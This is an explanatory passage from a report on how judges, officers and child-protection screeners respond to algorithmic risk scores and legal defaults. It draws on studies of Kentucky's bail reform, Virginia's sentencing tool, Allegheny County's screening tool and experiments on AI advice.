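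Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, used three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. Yet they made an exception for defaults, citing the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues. Jachimowicz and colleagues had run their own test for missing studies, which suggested that the missing studies had larger effects and that the true average was nearer 0.80. They advised caution, because such tests are unreliable when effects vary so much. Such studies could plausibly be missing, though, because researchers may not bother to study defaults when everyone already knows that they work, as Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022) point out in *Meaningless Means #1*.

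The corrections for publication bias are disputed. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) attributes the near-zero averages to an assumption that true effects are spread symmetrically around their mean. Because 91% of the observed effects are positive, a symmetrical distribution centred near zero implies that many negative results went unpublished. If most nudges instead do very little and a few do a lot, the same data can be explained without assuming that so many results are missing.

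There is good evidence that some defaults have large effects, and none of the corrections shows otherwise. But the estimate of 0.68 is a poor forecast for any particular form, especially one that professionals fill in about other people. The studies behind it mostly examined what people choose for themselves, and few of those choices had a right answer.

### A judge with correct beliefs who complies too much

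*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models the idea of changed stakes mathematically. A judge must jail or release each defendant after a tool has recommended one or the other. She and the tool's designer agree on how bad each mistake is, assigning a loss of J to jailing a man who would have caused no trouble and a loss of R to releasing one who then misses court or commits a crime. She has information that the tool lacks, such as how he answered her questions, and she understands exactly what its recommendation implies about his risk.

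In the model, she also personally suffers an extra loss, K, when she releases a man against a "jail" recommendation and he goes on to offend, but not otherwise.

Let p be her estimate of his risk, given everything she knows, including the recommendation. After a "jail" recommendation, releasing him costs her p × (R + K) on average, and jailing him costs her (1 − p) × J. She therefore releases him only if

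p ≤ J / (J + R + K)

Suppose J and R are both 1. If K were 0, she would release any man whose risk was 50% or less, but when K is 2, she releases only those at 25% or less.

If she correctly puts a man's risk at 40%, the public's expected loss is 0.40 if she releases him and 0.60 if she jails him, so he should go free. But her own expected loss is 0.40 × 3 = 1.20 if she releases him and 0.60 if she jails him, so she jails him. She decides wrongly because a mistaken release would hurt her more than it would hurt the public, not because she overrated or misread the tool, so training her to interpret risk scores wouldn't help.

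The larger K is, the more often the judge follows the recommendation and the less she uses her own knowledge. If K is very large, she departs from a "jail" recommendation only when she is practically certain that the man is safe. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a recommendation can then make her decisions worse than they would be with no tool. This could not happen to a judge who used the same information but faced no penalty for departing from the recommendation.

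### Why saying less can help

One remedy is for the tool to give no answer in borderline cases. Suppose it gives 100 men a risk score of 39% and another 100 a score of 55%, and the judge takes any score above 50% as a recommendation to jail. She then interviews each man. In each group, half the men make a good impression and half a bad one. In the lower-scoring group, the risk is 30% for men who make a good impression and 48% for those who make a bad one. In the higher-scoring group, the figures are 40% and 70%. Since J and R are both 1, the public's loss is the expected number of mistakes.

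| | Men scored 39% | Men scored 55% | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score shown, no extra cost to the judge | 39 | 35 | 74 |
| Score shown, extra cost of 2 | 39 | 45 | 84 |
| Score withheld from the judge | 41 | 35 | 76 |

Without the extra cost, she jails only the 50 men at 70% risk. With it, she jails everyone in the higher-scoring group, including the 50 men at 40%, which adds ten mistakes. If the tool withholds the score for all 200 men, she has to rely on the interviews alone. She releases the men who did well in the interview, because their risk averages 35%, and jails the others, because theirs averages 59%. She now jails the 50 men at 48%, whom she would have freed had she seen their scores, and this adds two mistakes. But she also frees the 50 men at 40%, which avoids ten.

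Withholding the score helps here because, in these cases, it distorted the judge's decisions more than its information improved them. This works only if the judge doesn't treat a missing score as a hint to jail. In this example she has no reason to, because the average risk of the 200 men is 47%. McLaughlin and Spiess also suggest that the tool give a distorting recommendation less often. If judges are too afraid to overrule "jail", the tool should recommend "release" in some cases where it would choose jail if it decided alone.

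McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, tested a related idea in an online experiment with 25 imaginary hiring decisions. Participants did best with an algorithm designed on the assumption that its advice would change only the decisions people were unsure about. With its help, they outperformed both unaided people and the best algorithm working alone. This supports targeting recommendations carefully, but doesn't show that people comply because they fear a penalty.

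### Where the extra cost comes from

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest two reasons to keep a recommendation. The first is that a bad outcome can lead to an audit or a malpractice suit, and a decision that followed the recommendation is easier to defend. A judge probably has more to fear from releasing the wrong man, which may be reported in the newspaper, than from jailing someone needlessly, which never comes to light. The second is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain. If the judge takes the recommended action as her reference point, doing worse than it feels like a loss. A judge who weighs losses three times as heavily as gains behaves exactly as if K were 2.

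Loss aversion also works in the other direction. After a "release" recommendation, the same judge would release men with risks of up to 75%, because jailing a harmless man against advice would feel like a loss. Lopsided fear of blame makes only a "jail" recommendation hard to overrule. Comparing how often judges depart from each recommendation doesn't settle which explanation is right, because a "release" recommendation can also protect a judge from blame if the release goes wrong, which is how Albright interprets evidence from Kentucky.

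Effort is also hard to distinguish from blame. Suppose that nobody punishes the judge for a bad release, but she must fill in a tedious form whenever she departs from "jail", which she counts as a loss of 0.5. She now releases a man only if p + 0.5 is no more than 1 − p, again a risk of 25% or less. In ordinary cases her decisions would look the same as those of a judge who fears blame.

If the form were tedious enough, the judge who wants to avoid it would jail a man she knew to be harmless, whereas the judge who fears only the blame for mistakes would always release him. If J and R both doubled and the form stayed the same, her threshold would rise to 37.5%. The other judge's threshold would stay at 25% if the extra penalty for a mistake doubled too, as it would under loss aversion. Raising the stakes should therefore make people less likely to keep an answer just to avoid effort.

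Social pressure can also make people less willing to follow the model. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), concern about how others would see their use of AI made participants rely on it less and perform worse, although only accuracy affected their pay. *Would I regret being different?* (2025) found that going against a norm on AI use increases regret, and that people regret relying on AI more than relying on human advice. In an office where colleagues distrust the software, overriding it may be safer.

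### People who stop saying "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro tested what happens when people can decline to answer and the AI is nearly always wrong. Across five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 participants six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The AI was a weak language model, which they chose deliberately. Participants could decline by writing "I don't know" or leaving the answer blank.

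In the first two experiments, which had no money at stake, people declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions when they had no AI, and 6% and 3% when they could consult one. In the other three, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and lost nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared whether or not people asked for it.

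| | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 3, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Experiment 3, money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Experiment 4, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Experiment 4, money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Experiment 5, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Experiment 5, money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Money made people a little more willing to decline in some comparisons, and those who could choose whether to ask the AI for help asked less often. But people with AI remained far less willing to decline than people without it. When no money was at stake, seeing the AI's answers reduced the share of correct answers by more than half, so the AI didn't only fill gaps in people's knowledge. People must also have accepted wrong answers in place of right ones they had or would have reached.

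These results favour an explanation based on advice. Blame can't explain them, because a wrong answer cost the same 10 cents wherever it came from. Nor can the effort of responding, because leaving a blank took the least work. The blank was also the default, yet people replaced it with an answer that was only shown to them. Anchoring is a poor fit too, because there is little room to adjust gradually from one animal or hairstyle to another.

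The confidence ratings also suggest that people answered because they believed the AI. In the first experiment with money, participants' average confidence was 38 out of 100 without AI and 74 with it. If 74 is read as a 74% chance of being right, answering had an expected gain of nearly 5 cents, so the payment scheme gave participants no reason to withhold an answer.

Marcoccia and colleagues leave the mechanism open. A ready answer also saves people the work of searching their memory, and money could have made them more willing to do that work. A fluent reply might end people's doubt before they notice that they don't know the answer. The participants saw explicit advice, so we can't tell from the experiments whether an answer looks more authoritative when it is pre-filled than when it is displayed. The experiments also don't test what people do when the AI is usually right, as most office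 tools would need to be.

### When several explanations apply at once

Outside the laboratory, more than one of these explanations tends to apply at once. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support for medical emergencies, quotes a surgical resident who said that as a junior trainee they might be "more afraid to go against what the AI says". The resident assumed that the AI had learned from the best standard of care, but had no idea how accurate it was. The resident was treating the AI's answer as implied advice, and quite possibly also feared blame. These two reasons reinforce each other, because ignoring a tool is harder to defend the more authoritative it seems.

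A police officer who leaves a VioGén risk level unchanged could have all four reasons for doing so. Raising it takes thought, the level comes from her own institution, she sees it before she decides, and she may expect questions if she departs from it. The acceptance rate can't show how much each reason contributes. Requiring officers to justify changes and measuring the new rate wouldn't be enough either, because writing a reason takes effort and also leaves a record that others can later hold against her, and either could increase compliance.

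## What did judges do when the law made the algorithm's answer the default?

In 2011, Kentucky made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Judges already had access to the scores, and the scoring method stayed the same, so any change in their decisions is unlikely to have come from better predictions. Researchers could therefore study the effect of adding a default in real cases, and test whether people follow it because it changes the consequences for them.

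### What the law required

Money bail is a sum a defendant must post to leave jail before trial. Kentucky bans commercial bail bonds, so defendants who can't raise the money can't pay a bondsman to post it. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) gives the example of Keith White, who was arrested there in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. A judge set his bail at $7,500, which he couldn't pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

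The Kentucky General Assembly passed HB 463, *An Act relating to the criminal justice system*, after the state's jail and prison population had grown for a decade. Under its bail section, if a defendant seems unlikely to flee, miss trial or endanger anyone, the court "shall order the defendant released" on either a promise to return or an unsecured bond, which requires no money up front. The same applies to moderate-risk defendants, except that the court must also consider conditions such as GPS monitoring or drug tests. The law set no such default for high-risk defendants.

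Although the Act defines "shall" as mandatory, the court decides how much risk a defendant poses, and the 2011 bail section doesn't mention the risk score. On the text alone, a judge who thought a defendant with a low score was likely to flee could lawfully set money bail. In 2012 the Kentucky General Assembly added an explicit duty to consider the score along with other factors, but left the final judgement to the court. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a brief for the American Constitution Society, describe release as the "presumptive default" for everyone the tool ranked as low or moderate risk. Albright calls it a recommendation. It was a presumptive default in this report's terms, because it stood unless the judge gave a reason.

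### The checklist and the telephone call

The tool, the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment, was a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions. A pretrial officer, who worked for the courts, interviewed the defendant and added up the points. A new charge while another case was pending counted for 7 points, and most other items counted for 1 or 2. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high.

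A man with another case pending (7 points), a past missed court date (2), a misdemeanour conviction (2) and a history of drug abuse (2) scores 13, which is moderate, so the default is release. If he also can't show a means of support, he scores 14, and there is no default.

Within 24 hours of the defendant's arrival in jail, the officer telephoned a judge and described him and the alleged offence. The defendant wasn't on the line, and no prosecutor had reviewed the charges. The judge heard the risk level but not the points, and decided in a few minutes. HB 463 calls for a written order when a court refuses release to someone it considers a flight risk or a danger. But Albright reports that in practice a judge could override the default by saying a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk".

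The default was far more lenient than the judges had been. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but before the law judges had set no money bail in only 32% of cases. Albright calculates that the state would have had to recommend release only for scores below 4, instead of below 14, to match what judges were already doing. Because the default in Kentucky conflicted with the judges' usual practice most of the time, it could change more decisions than in VioGén, where officers and software probably agreed on many cases anyway.

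### Release rates barely rose

Stevenson and Doleac found that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who got out of jail before trial rose from 63% to 67%. If judges had followed the default every time, it would have risen by 37 percentage points, so the actual increase was about a ninth of that. Within a couple of years, the release rate was lower than it had been before the law.

The median judge released only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, and so overrode the default about two thirds of the time. Some judges released more than 70% of these defendants this way, and others almost none. Differences in caseloads may explain part of this spread, but judges clearly also differed in how they treated the default.

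The change from 63% to 67% is a before-and-after comparison, and HB 463 made other changes at the same time. It required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours, which probably removed some of the easiest cases and lowered the release rate. It also gave many defendants who stayed in jail a credit of $100 a day towards their bail, which would have freed some people even if no judge had followed the default.

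### How much the recommendation itself changed

Albright tried to separate the recommendation's effect from that of the rest of the law. Her data cover about 131,000 cases between March 2011, when the state last adjusted the tool's points, and June 2013, just before it replaced the tool. She left out offences for which police were to issue citations under HB 463. She measured whether the judge's first bail decision was "lenient", meaning that it required no money, regardless of when the defendant left jail.

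One of her methods, difference-in-differences, uses high-risk defendants as a comparison group because the law set no default for them. If judges had become more lenient in June 2011 for some general reason, such as worry about crowded jails, high-risk defendants should have benefited too. Compared with that group, the rate of lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 15 percentage points from a base of 31%, a relative increase of about 50%. The increase appeared at every score from 0 to 13.

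This comparison has two weaknesses. It includes less than three months of data from before the law, which is little time to establish that the two groups were following the same trend. Judges also gave lenient bail to so few high-risk defendants that a general change in judges' attitudes might hardly have shown up among them.

Her other method, difference-in-discontinuities, avoids comparing very different defendants by looking at those near the cut-off, where a defendant who scores 13 gets the recommendation and one who scores 14 doesn't. After the law, lenient bail was 12.7 percentage points more common just below the cut-off than just above it. Part of that gap has other causes, because judges hear "moderate" for defendants just below the cut-off and "high" for those just above it, and felony convictions are more common in the higher group. But those differences existed before the law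 too, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 6.2 percentage points, a relative increase of about 40% over the 16% of defendants scoring 14 who got lenient bail.

Before the law, the officer and the judge could leave the risk level out of the call, and afterwards they had to discuss it. Some of the 6.2 points might therefore come from judges who had not been using the levels before. To estimate how often judges had used the levels, Albright looked at the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the default doesn't. The gap in lenient bail there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If judges react to a label in the same way whenever they hear it, they were using the levels in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9/9.9).

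Let L be the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high", and R the effect of the recommendation. The old gap of 6.5 points contains 0.8 × L, so L can be at most 6.5/0.8, or about 8.1 points. The 6.2 points contain R plus the remaining 0.2 × L, so

R = 6.2 − 0.2 × L

R is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points, so the recommendation alone raised lenient bail by 30–40% in these marginal cases. The range doesn't account for sampling error, and the two-point difference behind the 80% estimate isn't statistically significant, so 4.6 isn't a firm lower limit. Still, most of the effect seems to come from the recommendation.

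A simpler check supports this. About 7% of the cases were misdemeanours in which the defendant had no risk factors, and a judge doesn't need a score to see that such a defendant is low risk. Before the law, judges still set money bail in about a third of these cases. Afterwards, the share of lenient decisions in them rose by 14 to 15 percentage points, from 66%.

### How both studies can be right

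Stevenson and Doleac conclude that the reform had little or no effect on incarceration, while Albright, who measured something different, concludes that the recommendation had a large effect on judges.

| Outcome | Defendants | Change after the law | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left jail before trial | Low and moderate risk | From 63% to 67% | Stevenson and Doleac |
| First bail decision required no money | Low and moderate risk | Up about 15 points, from 31% | Albright |

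A defendant who can afford bail leaves jail whether or not the judge requires it. If the default spares him the payment, he counts as a change in the second row but not in the first. The Intercept (2020) cites a 2018 study by Stevenson, which found that the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law, and by more among those at low or moderate risk. Since the release rate for that group rose by only 4 points, the law probably helped more people avoid paying bail than avoid staying in jail.

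The studies also use different yardsticks. A 50% increase sounds large, but from a base of 31% it only brings lenient decisions to about 46%, so judges were still overriding the default more than half the time. The formula from the first section shows how often they gave way. With a match rate of 31% without the default and 46% with it,

c = (0.46 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31) ≈ 0.22

Kentucky judges followed the default in a little over one in five of the cases where they would otherwise have required money bail. The Dane County judge deferred about as often to a written recommendation that had no such law behind it. The two courts differ too much for a strict comparison, but the "shall" in Kentucky's law doesn't seem to have made judges much more likely to comply.

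Timing explains some of the remaining difference. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the initial increase in release without bail had disappeared, and Stevenson told The Intercept that judges "were going back to their prior ways". Albright's data stop in June 2013, so her estimates provide little evidence of how long the effect lasted. Kentucky switched to the Public Safety Assessment in July 2013, and the new tool may have contributed to the later decline.

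### Did the default protect judges from blame?

Albright sets out two theories of why a recommendation might affect judges' decisions. The first is that it matters only for the information it gives judges about the defendant's risk. Kentucky's judges already had the risk levels, so under that theory a recommendation based on those levels should have changed nothing.

On the second theory, a recommendation changes how much a mistake costs the judge. Suppose she is worried only about her reputation. If she requires no money and the defendant misses court or is arrested again, people blame her. If she sets money bail and he stays in jail, nobody can ever show that he would have behaved, but she still bears some cost for locking him up. Let m be the chance of misconduct if she is lenient, B the blame that follows, d the chance that money bail keeps him in jail, and D her cost if it does. She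 sets money bail when

m × B > d × D

If d is 0.5, D is 1 and B is 5, the judge demands money from anyone whose risk of misconduct is above 10%. If the legislature has recommended release, she can point to the recommendation when something goes wrong, which might halve the blame, B, to 2.5. Her threshold then rises to 20%, so she releases a man with a 15% risk without demanding money, although her estimate of his risk hasn't changed. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, the judge faced an extra penalty for defying a "jail" recommendation, whereas here she faces less blame for following a "release" one.

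Judges granted lenient bail more often, as the second theory predicts but the first does not. As Albright told McKay, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

The result is better evidence against the first theory than for the second, because other explanations also predict a rise. Judges may have followed the default because it was the law. They may also have read the cut-off as implied advice from the legislature, though about how much risk the public should accept and not about the defendant. The effort of overriding the default is a less plausible explanation, since it took only a few words.

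There is some direct evidence on blame. Albright cites a report that judges in New York City regularly said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a man out on low bail committed a lethal crime, and the district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail didn't fit the man's risk assessment. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, found that judges also used scores selectively to justify punitive decisions while dealing with heavy caseloads, legal duties and public scrutiny.

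Elections make a better test because they change how much blame a judge risks without changing the information a score gives about the defendant. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges seeking another term became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal shortly after the election, and the number of defendants who missed court or committed new offences changed little.

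This fits the idea that judges follow a recommendation when defying it is risky for them, but doesn't quite prove it. Judges near an election may become harsher towards high-risk defendants with or without a recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac cite research in which judges imposed harsher sentences as re-election approached. They also note that Kentucky's judges are elected, though in non-partisan elections. A default that only reduces the blame for release may not outweigh the pressure to look tough on crime.

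### Virginia's sentencing tool

Virginia tried something similar at sentencing. Its legislature, worried about crowded prisons, asked the state's sentencing commission for a tool to identify the 25% of non-violent offenders with the lowest risk. The tool recommended diverting these people, which meant probation, community sanctions or, for someone facing prison, a shorter stay in jail. It applied to people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences who faced jail or prison under the sentencing guidelines.

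Stevenson and Doleac found no increase in diversion after the state adopted the tool everywhere in 2002. The diversion rate among eligible offenders fell from 34% to 33%, although following every recommendation could have raised it by up to 25%. The share who went to jail or prison rose from 81% to 82%. The median judge diverted about 40% of the people the tool recommended for diversion, the strictest judges about 20%, and the most lenient almost 70%. Some judges may have had nowhere to send people, but diversion rates were also low in many of the state's most populous counties.

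According to Acast's *Megan Stevenson on Algorithmic Risk Assessment*, a podcast episode about the Virginia research, judges seemed to depart from the tool especially when the defendant was young. They may have seen youth as a reason for mercy, whereas risk tools generally treat it as a sign of higher risk. The episode's summary also says that judges unexpectedly gave lighter sentences to sex offenders whom the state's assessment rated as low risk.

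Virginia's tool gave advice and did not set a default. *Judging Risk*, a law review article on how judges use such tools, observes that states have generally made them advisory, not presumptive or mandatory. Kentucky's judges changed their decisions a little and Virginia's did not, but this is weak evidence that Kentucky's default made the difference, because the two states also differ in the type of decision, the period and the way they choose judges. Advice alone can affect sentences. Albright cites a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of cases where someone had miscalculated the sentence that the guidelines recommended. Judges' sentences shifted towards the mistaken figures.

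Stevenson and Doleac think the judges' incentives matter more than the tool. New Jersey's bail reform also included a risk assessment, and its jail population fell steeply. The governor appoints judges there, and two governors in a row had championed reform. Because the risk assessment was only one part of a comprehensive law, we can't tell from New Jersey's experience which part caused the drop.

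### When immigration officers lost the option to recommend release

Officers at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) decide whether to detain people during immigration proceedings. Albright describes a 2024 study by David Hausman, which found that release rates fell by 50% when the agency's risk tool stopped recommending release.

The agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so the study can't show how much of the fall came from losing the recommendation. Unlike Kentucky's elected judges, who don't work for the legislature, ICE officers work for the agency that altered the tool, and they could easily have understood the change as an instruction to detain more people.

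### Overrides differed by race

Kentucky's default was the same for Black and white defendants with the same risk level. Judges were still more likely to depart from lenient recommendations for Black defendants than for white defendants with identical scores, according to a summary of one of Albright's talks in the University of Minnesota's *ISyE Seminar Series*. The judges didn't see the defendants, but at the time their forms listed each defendant's race.

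Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* describes a 2019 study that found such a gap between Black and white defendants rated moderate risk. It quotes Stevenson's explanation that judges read "moderate" as close to low risk for white defendants and as a sign of higher risk for Black defendants. Judges can interpret a word like "moderate" more loosely than a percentage, and they never learned the points behind the rating.

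Judges can create a racial gap by overriding a default more often for one race than another, even when the default helps both groups. For example, judges with no default might release 30 of 100 white defendants and 30 of 100 Black defendants with the same score without requiring money bail. If a default leads them to release 18 more white defendants and 12 more Black defendants this way, both groups are better off, but their release rates now differ by six percentage points.

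The difference in overrides doesn't prove that an individual judge treated two similar people differently because of race. Defendants with the same score can have different cases, since the judge also hears the charges and the police account, and Black defendants may more often come before strict judges. Still, Green and Chen's online workers, who saw only a short profile of each defendant, also went above the algorithm's prediction more for Black defendants.

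Kentucky later stopped requiring judges to make some of these decisions. Adams Attorneys' *Kentucky Supreme Court Expands Availability of Pretrial Release* describes a statewide programme, starting in January 2017, that was meant to speed up release for low- and moderate-risk defendants accused of non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanours. Only defendants who didn't qualify still needed a judge to review their release, and for them the 2011 default remained. It was still in the state's bail statute in January 2025, according to FindLaw.

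## What do child protection and other officials do with a preselected decision?

Kentucky's law made release the default, but judges still had to state each decision themselves. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child protection staff use software that selects an answer in advance for some cases, and an office rule also makes one of the two possible answers harder to change than the other. The county adopted the software, called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in August 2016 and still uses it. For the first two and a half years, a fault made it display some wrong scores, which let researchers test whether staff followed the scores even when they were wrong.

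### From the phone call to the preselected answer

The process starts when someone, such as a teacher or a relative, reports a worry about a child. State law requires the county to investigate every allegation of abuse. If the report concerns neglect or a similar risk, the county can either open an investigation ("screen in" the report) or decline to open one ("screen out" the report). Reports of neglect and similar risks made up 79% of the total in 2017, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

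A call screener takes down the details, looks up the family in the county's records and then runs the tool. For each child in the home, a model estimates the chance that a court will order the child's removal within two years. It draws on earlier reports, court cases, time in jail and dealings with other county services. The software converts each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and uses the highest one in the household. (The county's public web page, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, calls this the likelihood of "harm". But removal is something officials decide, and a child can come to harm without it.)

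What the screener sees next depends on the score and the children's ages. Allegheny County Department of Human Services sets out the rules in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024):

| Highest score | Children in the home | What the screen shows | Preselected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | At least one under 16 | "High-risk protocol", no number | Screen in |
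| 1–12 | All aged 7 or older | "Low-risk protocol", no number | Screen out |
| Any other case | | The number | None |

If a family scores 12 and has children aged 8 and 11, the software selects "screen out". If the younger child were 6, the screener would see the number 12 and have to choose.

The screener makes a recommendation and a supervisor makes the final decision, which can go against either default. In *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023) explain that screening out a high-risk report requires a supervisor's explicit approval, while screening in a low-risk one does not. Investigators never see the score, so their findings can serve as a check on the screening decision.

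Most of the research covers an earlier version, which had only the high-risk default. The county called this default a "mandatory screen-in", even though it could be overridden, and also displayed the number. The county added the low-risk default in November 2018 and widened it a year later.

### Staff rejected more than a third of the preselected screen-ins

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reported in a footnote that staff accepted 61% of preselected screen-ins between December 2016 and November 2018. Researchers who studied overlapping periods and excluded different cases found rates of 63% and 66%. In its 2024 summary, the department gave no new rate and wrote only that supervisors override the defaults "regularly".

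These are match rates, so they don't show how far the default changed decisions. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, supply the missing comparison. They calculated the scores that reports from before August 2016 would have received. Staff had screened in 58% of the reports that would have qualified for the flag, and once the tool was running they screened in 71% of those that qualified. (That is higher than 66% because the fault left some qualifying reports without a flag and put flags on others.) With the formula from the first section,

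c = (0.71 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.31

Staff therefore changed their decision in about three in ten of the cases they would otherwise have screened out. The figure for Kentucky's judges was a little over two in ten. The overall share of reports that staff screened in stayed at about 45%, probably because the county can only carry out so many investigations. Staff made room for the extra high-risk cases by screening out more of the others.

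The default may have become stronger after the county replaced the model in November 2018. Staff then became much more likely to screen in reports under the high-risk protocol, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023). Yet the chance that an investigation of neglect or similar risks led to services for the family fell by 8 percentage points, which could mean the default was drawing in families who didn't need help. But the chance also fell for abuse reports, which the tool doesn't affect, so other policy changes probably explain part of the drop.

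### When the tool showed the wrong score

The fault was that some database queries wrongly returned zero when the tool looked up a family's history, so a parent with several earlier reports could appear to have none. Most of the resulting errors were small, and they tended to make the score too low. Screeners didn't know about the problem.

De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the score the tool displayed with the one it should have shown. Among reports that showed 11 to 15, staff screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and only about 30% of the rest. If staff had simply followed the display, reports showing the same score would have had the same chance of an investigation, whatever their correct scores. Investigators then accepted for services more than half of the investigated families whose risk the tool had understated and 15% of the others, so the screeners had good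 reason to worry about the first group.

Screeners had information that the faulty model lacked. They had spoken to the caller, and they could open the original records, which still had the correct values for entries the model received as zeros. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed. The tool displayed no inputs or explanation. If it had shown its inputs, a false zero might have alerted screeners to the fault, or it might have persuaded them that they didn't need to open the records.

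This pattern doesn't prove that anyone noticed a mistake. A screener who ignored the score and decided from the records would produce the same pattern, because the correct score is largely a summary of those records. This is quite plausible, since screeners review the file before they run the tool. But they can't all have ignored the score, because their decisions changed in August 2016. The study is strong evidence that staff didn't follow the tool blindly, but weaker evidence that people can tell when a prediction is wrong.

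Because of the fault, some reports that should have carried the "mandatory" flag did not. Staff screened them in about as often as the reports that did carry it, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. This is puzzling because, if the preselected answer had caused the rise from 58% to 71%, the reports without the flag should not have shown that rise.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a 2022 follow-up by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, offers two explanations. The first is that most of these reports still showed a high number, and only 10% of cases were wrong by more than five points. The second is that using the tool may have taught staff to pay more attention to family history in general. A third possibility is that the unflagged cases were worse than their correct scores suggested, since the errors weren't random and the researchers could partly predict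 them from details of the case. The flag itself could have had a large effect only if this third explanation is right.

### Wrongly flagged cases

Staff had more trouble correcting overstated risk. They screened in 57% of the reports flagged by mistake, compared with 66% of all flagged reports. That gap could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence that staff could tell which flags were wrong. Fogliato and colleagues, who studied the same months, counted only 41 wrongly flagged cases, and with so few, a rate near 57% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

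Their regression also compares these cases with similar reports that had no flag, controlling for the allegation, the screener and the month. A mistaken flag multiplied the odds of a screen-in by about 2.4, which would raise a 50% chance to roughly 71%. When staff screened in such cases, investigators were less likely to find that the family needed services. Both results point to automation bias, specifically errors of commission.

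Neither effect passed the paper's strict significance test, which allowed a 1% chance of a false alarm (the effect on screening had a p-value of 0.02). Fogliato and colleagues describe a "slight" tendency. It appeared only where screening out needed a supervisor's approval. The approval rule may have discouraged overrides, but these cases also had the highest displayed scores, so the rule may not be the reason.

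Interviews offer some evidence that the rule influences screeners. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) spoke to screeners who felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. Screeners also knew little about how the tool calculated the score, and some reran it with slightly different data to find out.

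### Does it help to have worked without the tool?

If screeners relied on skills learned before 2016 to correct the tool, this protection would weaken as new staff replaced them. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested this with 76 screeners. Eleven were "senior", meaning that they had handled at least 300 reports before the tool arrived and 300 after. Sixteen were "junior" and had never worked without the tool, and the rest were temporary staff.

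Junior staff followed the score a little more closely than senior staff. For otherwise similar reports, each additional point on the score raised the chance of a screen-in by 1.1 percentage points among juniors and 0.8 among seniors. Between scores of 1 and 20, this adds up to about 21 percentage points for juniors and 15 for seniors.

But juniors handled the fault just as well. When an unflagged report showed a score that was too low, each group was about 14 or 15 percentage points more likely to screen it in than a report that correctly showed the same score. Experience without the tool seems to matter less here than access to the original records. Still, the juniors worked alongside people who had worked without the tool, and supervisors from that time may have reviewed their recommendations. The results could differ in an office where nobody has ever decided without a score.

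### Effects on racial gaps

In Kentucky, judges overrode the lenient default more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and so the default widened a racial gap. Rittenhouse and colleagues found the reverse in Allegheny County. They analysed more than 100,000 reports from 2010 to 2020, comparing how screening decisions changed for Black and white children when the tool arrived. (Two of the three authors had built the tool under contract, though the county didn't commission this study.)

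| Gap between Black and white children in the chance of a screen-in | Before the tool | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 10.9 points | 2.0 points |
| Reports with the same score and similar details | 5.9 points | 2.7 points |
| The highest-scoring tenth | 10.6 points | 8.8 points |

The largest change was among the highest scores, where the software usually preselects "screen in". It came mostly from white families, whom staff had screened in less often than Black families with the same score. Some narrowing is to be expected from any default that pushes both groups towards the same answer. If staff give way in a share c of the cases where they would have disagreed, and c is the same for both groups, then

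gap with the default = (1 − c) × gap without it

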